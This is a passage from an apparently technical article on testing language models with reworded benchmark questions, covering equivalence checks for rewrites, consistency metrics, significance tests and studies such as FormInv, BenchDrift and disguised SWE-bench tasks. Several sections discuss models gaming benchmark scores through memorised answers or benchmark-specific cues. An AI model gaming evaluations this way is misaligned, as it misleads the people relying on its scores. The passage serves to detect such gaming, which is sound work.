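FormInv has eight families of rewrites, each of which changes one aspect of how a theorem is stated. Four change the surface wording or notation by substituting synonyms, rephrasing "for every", switching between active and passive voice, or changing symbols (n mod n becomes n % n). The other four reverse a comparison (√x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x), replace a term with its definition ("prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors"), restate the theorem in another mathematical vocabulary, or change a logical connective ("if and only if" becomes "exactly when").

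Keeping the families of rewrites separate makes a failure easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the reversed comparisons and GPT-4o failed none, but GPT-4o failed 10% of the definitions and Sonnet only 6%. A benchmark with many comparisons and few definitions would therefore favour GPT-4o. These gaps are based on few items, though, and Sonnet's failure rate on comparisons halved to 8.3% on the full set of theorems. The choice of family matters even more in a test for gaming, because the rewrites have to change the suspected cue.

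Language models write most rewrites, and they make mistakes. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to make one controlled type of change at a time, such as replacing prepositions or making a sentence more formal. People then checked whether each rewrite followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Between 64% and 92% of the rewrites passed, depending on the type of change and the model. Many of those that failed still kept the meaning, such as rewrites that changed more than the prepositions. Synonym rewrites changed the meaning more often, in at least 7% of cases for GPT-4o and 13% for DeepSeek-V3.

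Faulty rewrites can account for a large share of a test's apparent findings. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports a hand check of 937 apparent failures from the 560,000 tests that Cho and colleagues ran on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Only about 62% were real. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the task and the type of rewrite. Some of these false alarms came from the similarity score the tool used to decide whether two answers matched, because two acceptable answers can look different.

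### Checking that the meaning survived

Testers use five main kinds of equivalence check, each with its own blind spot.

| Equivalence check | How it works | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | A program turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists | Small edits that reverse or weaken the meaning |
| Two-way entailment | A model decides whether each text follows from the other | Changes the model overlooks, especially in unfamiliar kinds of text |
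| Computer algebra | A program works out whether two formulas are equivalent | Mistakes in translating between words and formulas |
| Human review | People compare the two texts | Subtle logical slips and ambiguous wording |
| Agreement across models | The tester looks for rewrites that most models fail after passing the original | Faulty rewrites that models still answer as the answer key expects |

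Embedding similarity is the easiest check to run and the weakest. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working system that used it to catch rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction. The system caught none of 56 such rewrites. One of them turned an order to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an order to administer it. The two texts still scored 0.96 out of 1, and the system raised an alarm only below 0.60.

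A higher cutoff wouldn't solve this, because similarity scores mostly reflect shared words. Changing a single word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful rewrite may replace nearly all of them. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a harmless change from "may be" to "may very well be" scores 0.96 and a negation scores 0.98, so any cutoff that rejected the negation would also reject the harmless change. The best embeddings Frias tested did better when faithful rewrites and reversals shared equally many words with the original, ranking the faithful rewrite higher 79% to 90% of the time, but testers rarely have rewrites matched this way. In *SPARTA* (2025), the best cutoff reached an F1 score of 0.749 against human labels, where 1 would mean accepting every valid rewrite and no invalid ones. Chataigner and colleagues found no single cutoff that worked for every type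 of rewrite.

Two-way entailment asks a more relevant question. If each of two texts follows from the other, they mean the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, built this into a fairly thorough procedure:

- GPT-4.1-mini writes several rewordings of a question.
- A filter removes any that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
- GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as an AI judge, checks that each rewording asks for exactly the same information.
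- A smaller model trained to recognise entailment has to accept the pair in both directions, with a score of at least 0.75.

The same model writes and judges the rewrites, so it may miss its own mistakes, though the entailment step gives some protection. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, they agreed that the two questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. That is good enough for measuring large effects. But if 5% of rewrites are faulty and a model changes its answer on 5% of questions, the faulty rewrites alone could explain those changes.

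How well an entailment model works also depends on the texts. The one Frias tried scored 0.83 at separating faithful rewrites from altered ones on one set of examples, but only 0.53 on a set written separately, where guessing would score 0.5. The second set had only 40 examples, so that estimate is rough. A tester should still check the filter on the texts it will be used on, preferably with rewrites by a different writer.

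Computer algebra is a much more reliable check where it applies. Thomas and Thomas used it for algebraic rewrites and also proved in Lean that reversing a comparison preserves its meaning. All 103 original theorems are formally verified, but the 657 rewrites are not, because most of them are English sentences that a program can't check directly. Someone first has to translate each sentence into a formula, and can fix or introduce an error without anyone noticing.

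People can compare any two texts, but they don't always agree. When two annotators reviewed 30 items in FormInv, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect. They settled their disagreements by discussion. Reviewers can also miss a fault that affects every result. After review, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, their benchmark of how AI judges respond to reworded instructions. One instruction in that version had reversed the meaning of the answers, so judges that understood both wordings appeared to contradict themselves.

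The new version of JudgeSense rewords the instruction and leaves the item unchanged, so it has 880 items but only 40 pairs of instructions. A person could read all 40 pairs in an afternoon, but Bellibatlu and colleagues had no independent reviewer do so for this release. They ran a check with AI models, which approved everything, but they disregard the result because the models had read the code that generated the instructions.

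### What the FormInv audit found

Comparing results across models can expose faulty rewrites without a formal proof or a reviewer for every item. The FormInv audit flags a rewrite if at least six of the nine models fail it after passing the original, because a faulty rewrite should cause nearly all models to fail, while a weakness particular to one model should affect only that model.

The audit was most useful for checking connectives. For example, one theorem states that if a number divides each of two others, it divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each", which also asserts the converse. The converse is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. The answer key still listed TRUE, so models that correctly answered FALSE were marked wrong.

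Of the 15 connective rewrites that the annotators examined, 7 (47%) had this kind of fault, and the audit flagged all 7. Models appeared to fail 22.2% of connective rewrites before these were removed, far more than in any other family, and about 11% afterwards. With only 15 items, the true share of faulty rewrites could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 70%, but even 25% would be enough to distort a benchmark.

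Thomas and Thomas then applied the method to MathCheck, a published benchmark whose authors had used GPT-4-Turbo to reword school mathematics problems. They ran four models on 129 groups, each made up of a problem and its rewording, and flagged a group if all four models passed the original and at least three failed the rewording. The audit flagged 4 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

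| Model | Groups fully correct, out of 129 | After removing 4, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

GPT-4o matched the answer key on three of the four flagged rewordings, and no other model matched it on any of them. The models began one group apart, so a change of three groups was enough to reorder them. The new order is no more reliable than the old one, because GPT-4o trails DeepSeek V3 by only one group.

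A more serious problem with this result is that the rule removes items most models fail, so a model that passes them always falls relative to the others, whether the items are faulty or merely hard. One of the flagged groups may come from a correct rewrite that most models failed. The original gives half an hour a day, the rewording gives 30 minutes a day, and the expected answer is 35. All four models multiplied by 30 without converting the minutes to hours, and got 2,100. Thomas and Thomas classify this as a rewording that removed a unit, and it may have removed one elsewhere in the problem. But half an hour is 30 minutes, so on that description the models made the mistake.

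Using models from several companies reduces this risk less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have done so 99.99% of the time. People also disagree on some of the items, so the models' shared answers weren't always unreasonable. Thomas and Thomas justify their six-out-of-nine rule partly with a calculation that assumes independence, though they acknowledge that models' errors are correlated.

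This circularity could remove the evidence of gaming that the tester is looking for. Suppose developers train most of the models in a panel against similar evaluators, and those models all come to depend on the same cue. A correct rewrite that removes the cue will make most of them fail, so the audit will discard it. It is safer to have people or a proof checker examine the flagged rewrites and remove only those with a demonstrable fault.

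The audit also misses errors. A hand check of 40 of the MathCheck groups found four faulty rewordings that the audit had not flagged. One changed "four times as old" to "four times more than", which on a strict reading means five times, but the models answered as if the meaning had not changed. In a separate trial with ten deliberately faulty or control rewrites, the audit flagged all eight that made a true statement false. It missed one faulty rewrite of a statement that was already false, because the answer FALSE still matched the key.

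### Collecting answers and choosing a baseline

Small differences in procedure can be mistaken for effects of wording, so a test should use the same settings for every phrasing. Thomas and Thomas gave models the same instruction throughout and, where they could, set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues also gave every judge the same limit on reply length and recorded refusals separately from unreadable replies. A tight limit can cut off a wordy model before it gives its verdict, and software may then misread the fragment.

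Even with identical settings, a model may not give the same answer twice. JudgeSense therefore asks each judge the same question again in the same words and uses that agreement as a baseline:

effect of rewording = agreement across two wordings − agreement across two identical runs.

When rating the coherence of summaries, Claude Haiku gave the same rating in 99.8% of identical runs and 79.2% of reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 points. For one of the two DeepSeek V4 Flash judges, agreement fell only 0.2 points, from 63.0% to 62.8%. But this judge was unstable even without rewording, and its ratings differed across identical runs on more than a third of the summaries. An effect of wording is hard to detect when agreement is already this low. Bellibatlu and colleagues report results with less than 90% agreement across identical runs but draw no conclusions from them.

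Repeating a question at temperature zero can also hide uncertainty, because a model that gives two answers almost equal probability may still produce the same one every time. In FormInv, repeating the originals at temperature zero produced almost no variation, so Thomas and Thomas also asked most of the models each question eight times at a temperature of 0.7. They called a failure systematic if the model got a rewrite right in at most a quarter of the runs. Of the theorems that Claude Haiku 4.5 got right in the original wording, 37.5% had a rewrite that it failed in this test, and for 35.4% the failure was systematic, so chance explains very little of Haiku's inconsistency.

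Repeated runs account for randomness, but not for a model's general sensitivity to wording, which can change its answers even if the suspected cue is irrelevant. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias. In a related experiment on two Llama 3.1 models, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with the effects of paraphrasing.

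A test for gaming therefore needs a second baseline, made of rewrites that keep the suspected cue. For the summariser, the tester would reword the summaries but keep the bullet points. The cue explains only the extra drop in the rating when the bullets are removed. The neutral rewrites should also change about as much text as the rewrites that remove the cue, because larger edits by themselves cause more changes in the output. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of altered text from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that Llama 3.1 8B changed on one medical task rose from 6% to 14%.

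If the neutral rewrites accidentally alter the meaning, this baseline will be too high and the test may miss a real effect. Counting changed answers can also miss one. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies, the share of answers that Qwen3-32B changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than after a paraphrase. But its underlying scores shifted consistently away from "professor" and toward "nurse" when the subject was changed from a man to a woman. Where a model's probabilities are available, comparing them detects smaller effects than counting changed answers does.

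### Measuring consistency

A flip is a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after a rewrite. The obvious summary is the share of questions on which a model never flips and is always right. Thomas and Thomas call this the semantic consistency rate (SCR):

SCR = theorems answered correctly in every phrasing ÷ all theorems.

The SCR falls as the number of phrasings grows, even for a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on wording. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each phrasing correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 6 phrasings right is 0.95⁶, or 74%. With 20 phrasings it is 36%. For a model with a 99% chance on each phrasing, the figures are 94% and 82%. So a 4-point gap in accuracy becomes a 20-point gap with 6 phrasings and a 46-point gap with 20.

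Differences in accuracy explain most of what looks alarming in the raw results. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 86.0% and an SCR of 50%, while DeepSeek V3 had an accuracy of 96.4% and an SCR of 82%. To see how much of that 32-point SCR gap came from accuracy alone, Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across all the items 10,000 times, recalculating the SCR each time. Shuffling preserves a model's accuracy but breaks any link between phrasings of the same theorem. The shuffled data had a gap of 40 points, so differences in accuracy are enough to produce the observed gap and more. The real SCRs were about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones because models' mistakes tend to cluster on particular theorems.

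Their second measure, the conditional inconsistency rate (CIR), counts only theorems that a model gets right in the original wording:

CIR = theorems with at least one failed rewrite ÷ theorems answered correctly in the original wording.

Thomas and Thomas left out rewrites that the audit flagged. To compare models on equal terms, they used the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 failed at least one rewrite of 2 of these theorems (4.7%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at least one rewrite of 18 (41.9%). The full benchmark had 84 such theorems, on which the two models' failure rates were 9.5% and 41.7%. Those 84 include theorems from the first edition, so this is only partly a new test. Most of the other models were too close together to rank.

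The CIR is a fairer measure, but it still rises as rewrites are added, because it counts a theorem as inconsistent if any one rewrite fails. With six independent rewrites per theorem, a failure rate of about 9% on each would produce Haiku's CIR, and a rate under 1% would produce DeepSeek's. A CIR is therefore hard to interpret without the number of rewrites per theorem. The audit tends to lower the CIR, because it removes any correct rewrite that most models fail.

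A judge can be perfectly consistent and wrong every time, like the evaluator that gives every answer a 7. JudgeSense gives such a judge its top score of 1.0. In the withdrawn version, the better answer always came first in some comparisons, and most judges earned perfect scores on those because of the layout. The SCR requires correct answers, but all the theorems in FormInv are true, so a model that always answered TRUE would score 100% on the SCR and 0% on the CIR.

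To catch models that simply agree, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each of the 50 theorems, usually by making one small edit such as dropping a condition. A model that always answered TRUE would average 50% accuracy across the true and false statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 93.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 89.3%, so neither had succeeded just by agreeing. Both were more consistent at rejecting false statements than at accepting true ones.

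### Testing for significance

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, first in the original wording and then in a reworded version.

| | Rewrite answered correctly | Rewrite answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Original answered correctly** | 150 | 24 |
| **Original answered wrongly** | 8 | 18 |

Accuracy falls from 87% to 79%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the fall, using only the 32 questions on which the model flipped. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the other 168 carry no information about a difference between the two versions. If b is the number of questions the model got right only in the original wording, and c the number it got right only in the rewrite, the usual formula is

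χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|24 − 8| − 1)² / 32 = 7.0.

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares models using the exact version of the test, which treats each flip as a coin toss. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur only 0.7% of the time.

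The test detects only a difference between losses and gains, so it can miss instability. If 16 answers had gone from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, accuracy would be unchanged and the test would detect nothing, even though 32 answers had flipped. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on a set of factual questions both in the original wording and by majority vote across the rewordings, yet the two results disagreed on 23% of the questions. The test is still suited to detecting gaming, because removing a cue that inflated the score should cause more losses than gains. Unfamiliar wording can also make questions harder, so a neutral rewrite is needed for comparison.

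Cochran's Q test serves the same purpose for three or more phrasings. The tester makes a table with a row for each question and a column for each phrasing, and marks each answer as right or wrong. The test checks whether the number of right answers differs between columns by more than chance would produce if wording made no difference. Questions that the model gets right in every phrasing, or wrong in every phrasing, don't affect the result. A significant result means that the phrasings differ in difficulty, but the tester needs further comparisons to find which ones.

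Thomas and Thomas suggest applying Cochran's test to each theorem separately. This requires several answers to each phrasing, for example from repeated runs. With only one answer to each, the test statistic, Q, always equals the number of phrasings minus one, unless the answers are all right or all wrong, so it can't show whether phrasing matters. Testing 103 theorems separately at the 5% level would also produce about five significant results by chance alone. Thomas and Thomas would correct for this by dividing the threshold by 103, which lowers it to about 0.05%.

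Both tests assume that the questions are independent, but several rewrites of one question are not. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), each of 100 programming tasks contributes five pairs of results. McNemar's test treats these as 500 independent pairs, so the paper also reports how many tasks improved and how many got worse. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid the problem in their error estimates by resampling whole items together with all their answers.

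The number of original questions limits precision more than the number of rewrites does. For an SCR of about 75%, Thomas and Thomas calculate a margin of error of 12 percentage points with 50 theorems, 8 with 100 and 6 with 200. They recommend using at least 100 theorems to detect differences of less than 15 percentage points between models.

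## What does it show when a benchmark score falls after rewording?

Suppose a model scores 87% on a published benchmark and 79% on a reworded version, and the tester has ruled out chance and faulty rewrites. Three possible reasons for the fall remain.

The model may have memorised the published questions and their answers. Developers can cause this unintentionally, because they train models on enormous amounts of web text, which can include benchmark questions. Training data written by another model can contain them too. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5, contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

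The score may also fall because the model learned cues specific to the benchmark. For example, if the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a model can learn to prefer long options. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that training on sample problems from a benchmark can teach a model such patterns. The model's score then rises even if it has memorised no answers and reasons no better than before.

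The third possibility is brittleness: the model's grasp of some problems is too weak to survive unfamiliar wording.

A benchmark score can fall after rewording because the model memorised the test items, relied on cues specific to the benchmark, or is brittle to changes in wording. Memorisation and reliance on cues make the score a gamed proxy, but brittleness does not. A tester needs other evidence to tell which of the three caused the fall.

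| Further test | If the model memorised answers | If it learned benchmark cues | If it is brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same style and difficulty | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| Reworded versions of those new questions | No further fall | Score falls if the rewrite removes the cue | Score falls |
| Answer options without the question | Beats guessing on published items only | Beats guessing on new items too | No better than guessing |

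A model can have all three problems at once, so real results are rarely this tidy.

### Memorised answers can survive rewording

A rewording test is a poor way to detect memorisation, because a model can learn an answer without tying it to one wording of the question. Yang and colleagues showed this by training models on reworded questions from HumanEval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), then testing them on the originals.

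| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These were small models from 2023, yet the HumanEval score was well above GPT-4's 67.0%. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions also raised the larger Llama model's score to 80.9%. If a model can apply an answer it learned from a reworded question to the original, it can presumably do the reverse. A steady score after rewording therefore doesn't rule out memorisation.

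New questions are a better test, but they may be harder or easier than the published ones. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for this by looking at how other models do on both sets. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the new questions, and the other models' results predict a score of 37% on the published ones. It scores 72%, which leaves 35 points unexplained. The paper calls this gap contamination whether or not any test question was in the training data, which makes its definition close to proxy gaming.

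One study trained 61 small models on benchmark questions, either in the original wording or reworded, and tested whether their scores would reveal it. Comparing their benchmark scores with their scores on new questions exposed 98% of them. Comparing with scores on reworded questions exposed 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. Among the models that the rewording test caught on GSM8K, the estimated score inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when measured with new questions, so the rewording test found less than half of the inflation.

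The pattern was similar in 20 models from established developers. None did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions, but in five cases a model did worse than expected on new ones, by 3 to 8 points. For example, Mistral 7B scored about 8 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its results on new problems.

ConStat also compares scores on different benchmarks for the same skill, though the results are harder to interpret. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. But Phi-2 could write out its reasoning on GSM8K and had to choose an option immediately on MathQA, which probably explains much of the difference.

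Three models that led a popular leaderboard in May 2024 had inflated scores on several benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that selection inflated them. The leaderboard had thousands of entries, and developers often merged existing models and chose the settings that scored best. This can inflate a score even if no model trained on a test question.

Comparing models with each other also largely cancels out the effects of faulty rewrites and general brittleness, which tend to lower every model's score. But it cancels out memorisation that is equally common in all the models too, and an unusually brittle model can look contaminated on the reworded questions.

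### Small falls and faulty rewrites

Without that kind of comparison, a fall is much harder to interpret. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) present a "Chameleon" detector that labels a model as overfitted to a benchmark if its score falls significantly after rewording. They had DeepSeek-V3 reword about 14,000 MMLU questions and left the answer options unchanged. For example, "The coronal suture joins the?" became "Which bones does the coronal suture connect?"

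Across 26 models, the number of correct answers fell by 2.15% on average, and the detector flagged 20 of them. In the version published that November, Cohen Inger and colleagues report an average fall of 2.75% across 32 models. With this many questions, even tiny differences are statistically significant. For example, Gemma 2 2B was flagged for falling from 47.3% to 46.5%. A significant fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from overfitting, brittleness or a few hundred faulty rewrites. The detector has no unpublished questions for comparison, so "overfitted" is too strong a label for the models it flags.

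In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found much larger falls across 23 models. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write two new versions of each question, one with synonyms and one with a different sentence structure. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points and changes in structure lowered it by 1.64. The gap between the two was smaller on SQuAD, where the model can read a passage containing the answer. Synonyms lowered the average SQuAD score by 3.38 points and changes in structure lowered it by 2.72.

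Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of language. But some of the synonyms changed more than the surface wording. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". The wrong options changed in the same way, with "Goal-setting" becoming "Objective-establishing". Llama had instructions to preserve technical terms, but the paper doesn't describe any human check that it did.

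Faulty rewrites could also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU. Suppose 17% of the reworded questions became unanswerable, and every model had to guess among the four options on those questions. A model with an original accuracy of p percent would then lose 0.17 × (p − 25) points, so more accurate models would lose more. Nobody has measured how many rewrites were faulty, and 17% is only a value that fits the results reasonably well.

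| Model | Original accuracy | Actual fall | Fall if 17% were unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 86.1% | 9.7 | 10.4 |

The calculation shows that a larger fall in a stronger model is weak evidence of memorisation, because the score of a model that was already guessing can hardly fall. The ranking of the 23 models on MMLU also hardly changed, which suggests that the cause affected all of them and was not memorisation by a few. The calculation doesn't show that the rewrites were faulty, since correct but harder wording would have a similar effect.

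### Brittlebench

If models depended on having memorised the exact wording, a paraphrase should lower their scores more than a few extra line breaks. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change in *Brittlebench*, along with typos and extra text, such as a persona. The table gives the fall in score from the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

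| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Characters added around the prompt | Extra text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

For most of these models, paraphrasing lowered scores the least. Llama 3.1 8B's score did not fall when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, but it fell by more than a fifth when characters were added around them. This looks like brittleness, but the models may still have memorised answers in a form that survives paraphrasing, as the 2023 experiment would predict. GPT-4o may also have made some questions easier by putting them into more standard language. GPT-5 is the exception, since paraphrasing lowered its score far more than added characters did.

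Faulty rewrites are a less likely explanation for this drop. An AI judge checked samples of every type of change, and three people checked the types most likely to damage a question. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the question still contained all the crucial information.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Each answer gets a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and the variance of these scores splits into two parts:

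total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Suppose a model always gets two questions right, always gets one wrong, and gets a fourth right in half of its phrasings. Its overall accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the result on the fourth question varies with wording, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 0.0625 averaged over all four questions. Wording therefore accounts for 27% of the total variance.

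In the real data, this share reached about half for some models. It is an upper limit that includes ordinary randomness, because each model answered each phrasing only once. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

### BenchDrift

The most dramatic figures come from BenchDrift, a testing system that IBM researchers published in August 2026. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, used it on eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models of December 2026. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. Mistral Large wrote rewrites of four kinds:

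- Linguistic rewrites change the wording or style, for example by turning a problem into a story.
- Referential rewrites change the names of the things in the problem.
- Pragmatic rewrites change the tone or context, for example by addressing the reader as an artist.
- Structural rewrites change the layout or organisation, for example by breaking one question into several.

A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, discarded rewrites that it classified as changing the answer. The eight models then answered each original problem and its remaining rewrites, and Llama 3.3 70B graded the answers. The paper reports three scores for each model: its accuracy on the original wording, the share of problems it got right in every phrasing, and the share it got right in at least one.

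| Model and benchmark | Right in every phrasing | Right in the original | Right in at least one phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 21.4% | 80.6% | 95.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between the two extremes averaged 74.7 points. As with FormInv's consistency rate, much of this follows from asking each question many times. The paper gives two counts of rewrites per problem, an average of 20.2 in its description of the experiment and roughly 13 in a later analysis. With 13 rewrites and the original, Phi-4 answers each GSM8K problem 14 times. If each answer independently had a 93.4% chance of being right, Phi-4 would get 0.934¹⁴ = 38% of problems right in every phrasing,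 almost exactly the observed figure. With 20 rewrites it would get 24%.

Compounding is therefore enough to produce Phi-4's entire gap. Across all 24 combinations, the same calculation with 14 phrasings predicts an average gap of about 93 points. The actual average is only 74.7 because, as in FormInv, a model's mistakes cluster on particular problems. The size of the gap alone is not evidence that models are unusually sensitive to wording.

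Strong models lose more correct answers than they gain after rewording, largely because a model that gets 93% right can gain at most 7 points but can lose 93. Thakur and colleagues also conclude from this that the best models' scores depend most on wording, but the strong models kept a larger share of their original correct answers. Of the GSM8K questions it originally got right, Phi-4 answered 41% correctly in every phrasing, compared with 6% for Mistral-7B.

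The results for individual types of rewrite are more informative because they don't compound. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, the most of any type. The figure was 41.2% for presenting the problem like a computer program and 27.9% for turning it into a story. Adding whitespace had the lowest figure, 11.7%, which serves as a rough baseline because the rewrite leaves every word in place. Some rewrites also turned wrong answers into correct ones, as the program format did for 21.6% of them.

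Some of this damage may come from faulty rewrites. One GSM8K problem is to find the total thickness of four books, given the thickness of two and how the other two compare with them. The rewrite that broke this problem into parts starts with the question of how much thinner the third book is than the second. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. The paper leaves out a passage of this rewrite, and the part it prints contains none of the measurements. If the missing passage doesn't contain them either, Phi-4's reply was correct. The paper's other types of rewrite include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which are hard to carry out without changing the problem.

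The paper acknowledges that nobody checked by hand whether the rewrites kept their meaning or whether the AI judge marked answers correctly. The researchers repeated the experiment with other models doing the writing, checking and marking. The ranking of the eight models by fragility barely changed, but the average share of problems lost to rewording fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%. Up to about a quarter of the measured loss therefore depended on which models ran the test.

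A tester with less money can use fewer rewrites. A single rewrite detected 30% of the problems on which an answer flipped under the full set of about 13, while five detected 74%, eight 88% and ten 93%. Answers flipped on 67.2% of problems under the full set, but the main results imply 74.7%, so this analysis probably used fewer rewrites than the rest of the paper.

Most of the evidence suggests that brittleness caused the flips, with an unknown contribution from faulty rewrites. Memorised wording could explain some of the lost answers, but not the ones that rewording corrected, and it should still help when a rewrite only adds whitespace. The most damaging types of rewrite were also largely the same across models, which would be surprising if each model had memorised different problems. But all three benchmarks were public, and without new problems for comparison, the study can't show how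 much memorisation contributed.

### Rewritten coding benchmarks

A more decisive experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that many models have partly memorised. It consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, and a model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it, partly because they knew of requirements that the tests checked but the problem report left out.

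Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured this recall by withholding most of the problem. They gave each model the task's identification number and a few fragments of the report, with no access to the code, and then revealed more fragments step by step. People checked whether the model produced details it hadn't yet seen. Each model did so on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the fix or the tests.

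A model that knows the answer may not rely on it, so the experimenters also disguised the tasks. They reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions throughout the project, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the bug. For example, a function group called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. After reordering or rewriting code, they ran the project's tests to confirm that whatever had worked before still did and that the bug remained. This is a much stronger check of equivalence than asking a language model whether two texts mean the same thing.

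The experimenters tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and of the four changes, renaming lowered them the most when used alone. The experimenters then disguised tasks created after the models' release, and success rates didn't fall. Most rewording studies lack this comparison. If the models were merely brittle, the disguise should have lowered their success rates on the new tasks too.

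The disguise made the new tasks take more work, but the models still solved them. On the older tasks, more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project, which suggests that the models had known where to look before the disguise. A model that knows a popular project will also fix its future bugs faster, which is useful to the people who maintain it. The knowledge counts as gaming only to the extent that people read the score as a measure of skill on unfamiliar code.

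A simpler approach is to compare scores on old and new tasks without rewriting them, but then a difference in difficulty can look like memorisation. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a best score of 19.25% on recent tasks, when the best systems were scoring over 60% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the new tasks came from projects that SWE-bench already used. The success rate was 22.96% on those tasks and 18.89% on the others, so familiarity with the projects seems to have helped only a little. The rest of the 40-point gap could come from memorised fixes or from harder tasks, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

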